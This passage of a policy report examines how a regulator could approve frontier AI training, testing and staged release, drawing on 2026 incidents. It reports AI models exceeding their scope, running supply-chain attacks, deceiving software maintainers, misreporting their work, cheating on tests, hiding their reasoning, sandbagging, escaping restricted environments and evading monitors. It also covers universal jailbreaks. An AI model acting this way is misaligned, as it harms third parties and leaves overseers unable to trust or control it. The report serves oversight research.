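- safety measures strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the developer expects;
- the security of every data center involved, and of the employee accounts and software that give access to the model.

The board pays most attention to the predictions, because they determine how much safety and security the run needs. If it can't verify the developer's reasoning, it will probably reject the application. It may accept a wide tolerance range for an unusual model if the developer narrows the range during training. The agency could rate the security of data centers in advance by the attackers they can withstand, from ordinary criminals to foreign governments. A developer could then choose a site with the right rating without needing a new inspection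 for each project.

If the application succeeds, the board issues the Training Authorization, which fixes the model's design, schedule, compute budget and approved data centers. The developer may begin training once it has notified the agency. Missed deadlines can delay the final decision on release.

*Certified Safe* proposes that two agency teams work in parallel during the several months it takes to train a frontier model. One inspects the sites and compares the model's progress with the predictions. The other works with the developer on two documents for the release gate. The agency leads on the Certification Basis, which lists the requirements for release, and the developer drafts a plan of experiments to show that the model meets each one.

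This overlap saves time and lets the agency respond to what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration adds "special conditions" to its standard rules when an aircraft has unusual features, and it added 32 for the Airbus A380. Similarly, if tests midway through training suggest that a model will be able to navigate the internet by itself, the agency could require it to obey the website files that list which pages automated visitors should avoid. But both sides begin to negotiate before they know what the finished model can do, so a late surprise may force them to renegotiate the requirements.

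Salvador suggests that requirements should depend on where the developer will use the model. A model that only trusted employees can use might face fewer requirements about bias, for example. The July attack is a reason not to relax the requirements on hacking and unauthorized actions in the same way.

### Checkpoint tests

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an unfinished model. Testers can examine it while training continues, and compare its scores with the forecasts in the application. A simple rule would be to pause at checkpoint k if

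mₖ > fₖ + dₖ

where m is the measured score, f is the forecast and d is the margin agreed beforehand.

On the hypothetical cyber scale from the previous section, a model reaches Level 3 if it completes at least 20 percent of simulated break-ins. In this example, a developer expects its new model to complete 15 percent of them by the end of training, so it plans security for a Level 2 model. Each checkpoint test consists of 200 attempts.

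| Share of training completed | Forecast | Pause above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| 50% | 8% | 12% | 17% |
| 75% | 12% | 17% | Not reached |
| 100% | 15% | 20% | Not reached |

At the halfway point the model completes 34 of the 200 break-ins, or 17 percent. This is above the pause line and already higher than the forecast for the finished model. The 95 percent confidence interval extends to about 23 percent, so under the rule for unclear results the model would count as Level 3. The developer stops training, raises its theft protection to the Level 3 standard and submits new forecasts. Training resumes if the board accepts them.

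A wider margin would reduce false alarms but miss more real surprises. With a margin of four points, a model whose true success rate at the halfway point was exactly 8 percent, as forecast, would score above 12 percent by luck in just under 2 percent of tests. But a regulator might test five abilities at four checkpoints. If each of the 20 tests had the same error rate and the errors were independent, about 30 percent of training runs that went exactly as forecast would still stop at least once. With the same margin, a model whose true rate was 15 percent, nearly twice the forecast, would avoid a pause about 14 percent of the time.

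*Certified Safe* reserves forced pauses for more extreme cases. When a result falls outside its forecast range, the developer first revises its forecasts. If the new forecasts point to a much more capable model, it also has to improve security. The board can stop the run if it would probably have rejected the revised forecasts in the original application, or if, for example, the model matches the world's best only a third of the way through training. To limit the cost of testing, the proposal would allow testers to run short, cheap tests very often and the full set less often. They would also have to fine-tune each checkpoint before testing it, since an unfinished model may have an ability it can't yet use on request.

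### How accurate the forecasts are

Developers can forecast a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, better than they can forecast its abilities. As training compute C increases, the loss tends to follow a curve of the form

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where E, A and α are constants that the developer estimates from small, inexpensive training runs.

A smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in a dangerous ability. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps and the model has to get every step right. A model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time completes 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, of the break-ins, while one that succeeds 95 percent of the time completes about 36 percent. *Certified Safe* concedes that methods for predicting test scores from forecast loss may miss abilities that appear abruptly. New techniques can also make a forecast wrong. Existing models became more capable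 without any further training when researchers found that models do better if they write out their reasoning.

Evidence from 2026 suggests the margins need to be wide. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1", published in January, found that models' time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 and the faster one by about 17. In March, METR corrected its method, which cut its figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, so a change in method can use up part of a developer's margin. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert it surveyed appeared to be substantially underestimating AI progress.

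These findings concern the field as a whole, and a developer with private data from its own small runs should be able to forecast its next model more accurately. Outsiders can't judge how accurately unless they see the forecasts before training starts. Training authorization would create a record of those forecasts, and after a few projects the regulator could set its margins based on the errors in them.

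Forecasts of a model's abilities also don't predict how it will behave. Many models were capable of attacking Hugging Face but didn't, so a checkpoint test of hacking skill alone would have missed the behavior that mattered in July. OpenAI has since built a test that tempts a model to attack the surrounding systems when its assigned task is very hard or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. A training plan could also set a limit on such attempts, although a model that recognizes the test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

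### Rules for internal use

Existing laws give officials some information about internal use but little control over it. According to Kwon and Casper, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send regulators confidential summaries every quarter. Developers must also review their assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. The summaries don't include the underlying test data, and developers don't need regulators' approval before the use begins.

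The EU's AI Act probably covers many internal systems, because it applies when a company puts a system into service for its "own use". But its code of practice requires detailed reports only for models on the market. A federal bill introduced in 2025 would let officials demand code and weights but block only releases outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper contrast this with drug trials, which the FDA oversees from the start, and with nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site.

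More disclosure would help a regulator decide what to inspect. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers report on an internal model's capabilities, its uses, its safety measures and how the company governs it. But a developer can disclose all this and keep using a dangerous model.

A gate for internal use needs a clear trigger. A regulator could require approval before a developer first lets a model above a certain capability level run code, reach the internet or access the systems that train other models. These permissions are easier to check than "deployment", because a model can move gradually from experiments to everyday work.

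OpenAI adopted internal rules of this sort after the July attack. The company acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

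Outsiders have reason to check such systems. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

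The hardest case is a company that hides its internal use. *Certified Safe* rates this as a "deep" problem, one that could defeat approval regulation unless much more work is done on it. Large training runs are hard to conceal because they require so much computing power. After an approved run, however, the developer has the model and can secretly copy it for its engineers. The proposal relies partly on employees to report violations. SB 53 protects some of those employees, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent provision.

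### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, which gives an idea of what a forced pause might involve.

| Pause | What stopped | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Use of frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | Case by case, once new controls were in place |
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
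| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | August 28 |
| Anthropic, announced August 31 | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 20 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | October 1 |

The last pause, at OpenAI, followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. The company set teams of agents to attack its own defenses, and the agents found ways to escape their restricted environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the faults before it resumed training. Anthropic described its own pause in "Improving our alignment and security efforts".

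In August, OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even $15 million is 1.5 percent of the cost of a billion-dollar training run, so the delays probably mattered more.

The companies chose when to stop and when to start again. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans to delay Astra. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026. A company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up or pull ahead.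 A legal approval requirement would apply the same conditions to every developer under the regulator's jurisdiction, though it couldn't bind foreign competitors.

### Objections

Critics can argue that an agency can learn too little from a plan about a model that doesn't exist yet. This is a strong objection to approving a model's abilities in advance, because forecasts of them are so uncertain. It is a weaker objection to approving the rest of the application, because an inspector can examine the data center, try to break into it and confirm that the developer has a working procedure for stopping the run. The agency doesn't need an accurate forecast of everything the model will do if it treats the authorization as permission to begin under those conditions, and not as a finding that the model will be safe.

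Another difficulty is that companies now keep changing a model after they first train it. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February. No single change looks important, but by March the model may have very different abilities. The company may also have made several versions of it for different jobs. Even the EU's code, which requires a new assessment after a material change, lets the developer decide what counts as material.

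Developers could compare each new version with the last one the regulator approved, instead of the version just before it. Suppose every update raises the success rate on break-ins by 1.5 percentage points, and the regulator requires a review after any increase of more than 3 points. If the developer compares each version only with the previous one, ten updates can take the rate from 5 to 20 percent without a review. If it compares them with the approved version, the third update triggers a review. This requires frequent testing, but developers could automate most of it.

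The objection that approval would slow research is partly right. Even safe projects would have to wait for authorization, and false alarms would later stop some of them. Repeating the test would reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, a model that matched its forecast would exceed the pause line twice in a row only about 3 times in 10,000. But if a pause required two high results, the regulator would catch the model with a true rate of 15 percent only about three quarters of the time. A cautious regulator could stop training after the first high result and let it resume quickly if the second was normal.

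Advance ratings for data centers would shorten the initial wait, and the compute threshold would exempt most research. Companies might still forecast far higher scores than they expect, so that no result could trigger a pause. *Certified Safe* responds that an inflated forecast would make them pay for stronger security than the model needs. That would deter them only if the extra security costs more than the pause they hope to avoid.

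## The tests required before anyone outside gets access

The training plan contains forecasts of a model that doesn't exist yet. By the time a developer wants outsiders to try the model, the regulator can ask for measurements. An application for limited release would contain:

- *capability tests*, which measure whether the model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a company's network;
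- *safeguard tests*, which measure how much effort it takes to get past the refusals, classifiers and monitoring;
- *conduct tests*, which measure what the model does without being asked, for example whether it stays within the limits of its task;
- *security evidence* about people who might steal or copy the model;
- a *safety case*, which is a structured argument that the model is safe in a particular setting.

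Large developers already compile much of this voluntarily. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers attempts to bypass the model's refusals, how well it follows restrictions, and its dangerous capabilities. It also has sections on outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior in models. OpenAI published the card on September 3, the day it began releasing the model, and did not need anyone's permission for the release.

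### The certification basis

Salvador's certification basis, the regulator's list of requirements for release, covers all outside use. The same method would suit a limited release, with requirements written for a small group of vetted users.

In aviation, such requirements can be very exact. *Certified Safe* notes that a twin-engine airplane must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet above the runway. Emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Salvador wants requirements for AI models to be demonstrable, specific and comprehensive. A requirement is demonstrable if a test can reliably separate models that meet it from models that don't. It is specific if it sets a number where possible, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers on a test of social bias. Together, the requirements are comprehensive if a model that meets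 all of them is ready for release.

Regulators will find it hard to write test requirements that are both specific and comprehensive. *Certified Safe* warns that very specific requirements can leave out important risks and still give an impression of safety. It suggests relying more on general principles at first, while regulators have little experience. Drug regulators have an easier job because they usually know which harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, for which researchers have established measurements and statistics. An AI regulator would have to work out how a model might cause harm. Salvador suggests using public comments and commissioned studies to help find risks that officials miss.

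A long list of required tests also increases the risk of rejecting a safe model by mistake, just as frequent checkpoint tests increase the risk of a needless pause. If a model meets all 40 requirements on a list, and each test independently has a 95 percent chance of correctly passing it, the model has only a 13 percent chance of passing every test. At 99 percent per test, that chance rises to 67 percent. The regulator therefore needs either very accurate tests or fixed rules for repeating them.

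The developer proposes an experiment for each requirement. The Federal Aviation Administration publishes guidance on how to demonstrate compliance with common requirements, and *Certified Safe* recommends similar guidance for AI. The developer submits results as they become available so the agency can start checking them early. The agency has full access to the model, including its weights, and repeats a sample of the experiments. Salvador recommends that the agency keep secret which experiments it chooses to repeat and build up its own private set.

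If the model appears to fail a requirement, the board can ask for more evidence. If the board decides that the model can't meet the requirement, the developer can change the model or narrow the release. Changing the model means repeating a large sample of the earlier tests, so many developers would probably prefer to narrow the release, for instance by withdrawing a tool that the model misuses. The agency also has to make sure the developer releases the same model it submitted, which *Certified Safe* describes as a significant challenge.

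### What a capability test can show

A model that succeeds at a dangerous task has shown it is capable of that task, at least under the test's conditions. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

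According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the test network had no human defenders and one of Windows' protections was off. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization.

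A failure is harder to interpret than a success. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded more failures than successes for a model that could do the task. Testers can therefore treat a failure as a limit on what a model can do only if they drew out its best performance. This process, called elicitation, might involve giving the model more time or better tools, or fine-tuning it so that it stops refusing. AISI has found that raising the limit on computation changes the measured capability of AI agents, and it describes even its Zero Energy results as minimum capabilities.

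*Certified Safe* would have testers use the elicitation methods available to users in the planned release. That seems reasonable for judging what those users could do, but someone who stole the weights could use any method. Tests that determine how well the developer must protect the weights should therefore use the strongest elicitation methods available.

The certification basis should also specify which success rate counts. In a test by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra averaged a 59 percent success rate on long cyber scenarios, against 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. For an attacker who can try again, succeeding at least once matters more than the average. A model that succeeds in 20 percent of independent attempts has an 89 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

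Regulators need to read records of the test runs as well as the scores. The Decoder reports that all five models in an AISI study tried to cheat on cyber tests, in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs.

OpenAI's experience with Astra shows why the burden of proof matters. On August 7, 2026, the company told Axios that after internal tests it "cannot rule out" that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Less than four weeks later, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. A rule that assigns unclear results to the higher level would have restricted the model in August, while a regulator that had to prove danger would have had to wait for that conclusion.

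### A randomized trial with novices

The tests above measure what a model can do by itself. For biological weapons, how much the model helps a person do the laboratory work may matter more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a clinical trial of that help.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The chatbots were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The researchers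 registered the trial in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Result | Chatbots and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The chatbot group did have a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 monitored steps in the procedures. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could have been a moderate reduction or more than a doubling.

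Without a control group, observers might have credited the chatbots when 69 percent of novices with chatbots grew cells, but 55 percent of the control group did so without them.

The trial had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but only about a third as many did. At that rate, the trial had roughly a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

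A regulator therefore shouldn't accept "no significant difference" as proof of safety, because a small trial can easily produce that result. It could instead require the top of the trial's confidence interval to fall below a limit, such as a doubling of the success rate. The biology trial would have failed this rule even though it found no significant difference. Drug regulators use similar rules in non-inferiority trials, where a company must show that its drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin.

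Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants had only four hours of training with chatbots, and 40 percent of the chatbot group never uploaded an image for analysis. More skilled users might have benefited more, and the models tested are now well over a year old. An eight-week trial would be hard to repeat for every new version. Running one occasionally might be more useful, to check whether cheaper tests predict how much help people get from the models.

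### Safeguards and security

Testers measure a model's abilities with its safeguards off, and then must test how well the safeguards work. A common method is to time how long experts take to break them. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, describes the institute's search for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. The time the institute needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. It still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

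This kind of result measures how much work an attacker has to do. Several hours may be enough protection if the developer can detect the attempt and close the account in that time, so the application should include a test of that response too. The figure can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer should have to repeat its safeguard tests when a new method of attack appears, even if the model hasn't changed.

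The training plan already covers protection of the weights. Outside access creates further risks, because someone can learn about a model by sending it many questions. *Certified Safe* mentions researchers who recovered significant information about the design of proprietary models this way. A competitor could also train its own model on the answers. The application for limited release should therefore report attempts to copy the model through the same access outside users will have.

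### What the model does without being asked

A capable model may rarely do anything harmful, and a less capable one may try often and fail. The rate of completed attacks depends on both:

P(attack completed) = P(attack attempted) × P(success if attempted)

AISI studied unprompted attacks in a simulation before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and published its results on September 28. The models had a security task with a limited scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra went outside that scope and completed a supply-chain attack, which puts malicious code into software that other programs rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. GPT-5.5 never did, but it had a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

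Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this answer as approval, even after writing in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

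AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, so the 29.2 percent is not an estimate of what would happen in public use. Astra's greater skill may explain part of its higher rate, but it can't explain all of it, because AISI also saw more attack activity from Astra in general.

OpenAI's evidence suggests the opposite trend. The company simulated how the models would behave on its employees' programming tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra also did better than Sol in OpenAI's test with very hard or impossible tasks. Astra could well be better behaved in ordinary programming and worse in the situation AISI constructed. A requirement that a model "stays within scope" is therefore too vague, and the certification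 basis would have to specify in which situations and how often.

Some of this behavior has occurred outside simulations. In an earlier cyber exercise, AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was too likely to exceed its authorization and did not always tell users accurately what it had done.

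GPT-6.1 was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* points out that a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, as OpenAI wants, may also push past a limit that a user has set. A regulator that looked only at average performance could have taken GPT-6.1 for an improvement.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations. The case shows that conduct tests can stop a release even when a company has strong commercial reasons to go ahead. It is less useful as a model for regulation because outsiders can't check the decision.

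OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Its safety summary, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of conduct. But GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 on this, or OpenAI may have accepted a lower standard. A numerical requirement, written down before the tests, would let an outsider tell which.

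### When a model recognizes the test

Models may recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior in real use. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

A simple calculation shows how much weaker. Let π be the regulator's initial estimate of the probability that a model would misbehave in real use, and let r be the probability that such a model recognizes the tests and behaves well throughout. Suppose that it fails otherwise, and that a well-behaved model always passes. After a pass, the probability that the model would misbehave is

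πr / (πr + 1 − π).

If the probability of misbehavior before testing (π) is 10 percent, and the chance that a misbehaving model recognizes the test and passes (r) is also 10 percent, a pass reduces the probability of misbehavior to about 1 percent. If r is 80 percent, a pass reduces it only to about 8 percent. More runs of the same tests don't help, because the model can recognize all of them by the same signs.

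Bad behavior in a test is still a reason for concern, but it is also harder to interpret if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Astra sometimes justified going out of scope by reasoning that its action was harmless, and a model has more reason to believe its action is harmless if it thinks it is in a simulation. AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its result.

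One response is to make tests more like real work, as OpenAI did with its employees' tasks. AISI recommends using information from past incidents, but says testers also need to find failures that no earlier model has shown, which it considers an unsolved problem.

Testers can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but this is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI concludes that researchers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. Full access to a model's weights would let a regulator look for signs of deception in its internal computations,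 or fine-tune it to bring out abilities it may be hiding.

Developers can also rely less on the model's good behavior by blocking its internet access or having a separate system approve risky actions, so that a bad decision does less damage. AISI thinks sandboxing and monitoring may be needed for this reason, but warns that both could become less reliable as models improve.

### Joining the evidence

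In the safety case, the developer has to explain why these results together show that the risk is acceptable, even though each has its own weaknesses. *Certified Safe* suggests using Goal Structuring Notation, which engineers have used for aircraft, submarines and railways. Developers put the requirement at the top of a tree, divide it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each one.

Suppose a regulator requires that a limited release to vetted security firms must not lead to a serious attack on a real network. The developer might divide the argument by the ways in which an attack could happen:

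| Route to an attack | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A user misuses the access | The developer detects misuse and cuts off access before serious damage | Identity checks; timed attempts to defeat the safeguards; practice responses |
| The model attacks without being asked | Attempts are rare, and other controls stop them | Conduct tests with safeguards off, then on |
| Someone steals the model | The protection withstands the attackers the regulator has specified | Attempted thefts by outside experts |

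The board would check each claim, then ask whether the developer has left out a route and whether several claims depend on the same evidence. If the conduct tests and the monitoring system both rely on reading the chain of thought, for instance, a model that hides its reasoning could defeat both.

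## Limited release as a trial stage

Once the regulator accepts a developer's safety case, a restricted group of outsiders can start using the model. This release is a trial, so the developer and the regulator write down beforehand what they want to find out, and which results will lead them to widen the release, hold it where it is or end it. Companies already restrict access to new models for many reasons, some unrelated to safety, but restricting access doesn't by itself make a release a trial. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, it offered the model to subscribers in stages because it couldn't predict demand and had limited computing capacity.

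### Designing the trial

Suppose a developer wants to offer the advanced functions of a model at Level 3 on the earlier cyber scale to organizations that defend computer networks. The table compares one possible trial design with a commercial preview that has no exit criteria.

| Choice | Preview with no exit criteria | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Partners and customers the developer picks | Organizations that meet published conditions, drawn by lot if too many apply |
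| Which functions | Whatever the developer chooses to offer | Searching for flaws at first; later, writing exploits against the user's own isolated systems |
| What the developer logs | What it needs for billing and its own monitoring | Requests, answers, tool use, permissions, blocked requests and total hours of use |
| What users must report | Nothing in particular | Any action outside the permitted scope, within 24 hours, even if it did no damage |
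| How long it lasts | Until the developer decides | An agreed amount of use, and at least 90 days |
| What happens next | The developer decides | Rules written before the trial widen, hold or end the release |

The total hours of use matter because three incidents in a thousand hours would be alarming, while three in ten million might not be. The trial's length should also depend mainly on use. If most participants never try the exploit-writing function, 90 days will reveal little about it. The rarer the harm the regulator wants to detect, the more use the trial needs. A minimum number of days is still useful because some harms, such as a flaw the model adds to a company's software, may take weeks to discover.

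Serious harms should be too rare to count, so participants have to report even actions that did no damage. A failed attempt to enter a stranger's network, for example, shows that the model might succeed another time.

Logs can also expire too soon. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable class of models, and deletes the data afterwards in almost all cases. Retention helps it catch attacks spread over many requests, but an investigator who learns of a break-in after two months would probably find the logs gone. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, some vetted security customers can for now keep an arrangement under which Anthropic stores none of their data. Customers have good reasons to want that, but a trial needs records that are kept for some time after it ends. The regulator could make keeping them a condition of taking part, and limit who may read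 them.

For the trial above, the rules might be:

- *Widen* the release if the participants reach the agreed amount of use, no unauthorized action reaches an outsider's system, and the developer stops at least 95 percent of staged attacks within 30 minutes.
- *Hold* it if use falls short, or if an incident has no explanation yet.
- *End* it if the model attacks an outsider's system and the monitoring misses it.

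The regulator's own testers would stage the attacks from ordinary participants' accounts, without warning the developer's monitoring staff. The numbers are illustrative.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that people might use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive posts. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, followed by versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion. The release took nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), and OpenAI studied the model internally and with outside partners during that time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes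 the aim as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

OpenAI looked for misuse and reported "minimal evidence" of it. It also cited the model's beneficial uses, its partners' research and discussions about how to publish such work responsibly. It weighed these factors by judgment rather than against a fixed limit.

Each stage of the GPT-2 release made a larger model available for anyone to download, and OpenAI couldn't take it back. The lack of misuse of the 355-million-parameter version was direct evidence about that version only, and OpenAI had to guess how far it applied to a model four times the size. A trial of the kind in the table would keep the model the same and widen access to it.

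A limited release can serve as a trial stage only if the weights stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had more specific reasons for restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasts OpenAI's general caution about GPT-2 with the known danger of a model that could show attackers flaws in nearly all important software. According to its system card, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. Anthropic's safety policy didn't require it to withhold the model from the public.

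Anthropic gave selected organizations access for defensive cybersecurity only. Its *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It calls the arrangement a "gated research preview" and gives no end date and no test for wider access.

Anthropic used classifiers to monitor three categories of use, but didn't block any requests because it had vetted the users. The first category covered uses that are almost never legitimate, such as writing computer worms. The second was exploit development, which has some legitimate purposes but can do great harm. The third was searching for flaws, which is usually harmless.

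In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on May 22. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent deserved the rating. But the projects' maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them. Anthropic concluded that security work now depends less on finding flaws than on checking and fixing them.

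In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a reason to withhold those details, because publicly describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. A regulator could have examined them in confidence, which would have addressed much of Schneier's complaint.

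The update mostly provides evidence of benefit. Anthropic didn't report how often its partners' requests triggered the misuse classifiers, or whether the model did anything the partners hadn't authorized. A regulator would need both pieces of information to decide whether to widen access.

On June 2, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. The new group included power, water and healthcare organizations, which were largely missing from the first group. Anthropic also said it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for general release. A week later it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class that passes risky requests to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that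 less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

Anthropic said the strength of Fable 5's new classifiers was the deciding factor in moving to a public release. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat them without finding a universal jailbreak, although AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. The restricted release to Glasswing partners had tested how useful the model was to defenders, but Anthropic could learn little from it about how well the safeguards would stop attackers, because it had never blocked the partners' requests.

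Anthropic has since widened access one function at a time. According to the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lets every Fable 5.1 user search source code for flaws. By November, vetted organizations could apply for access to the more dangerous functions through verification programs.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

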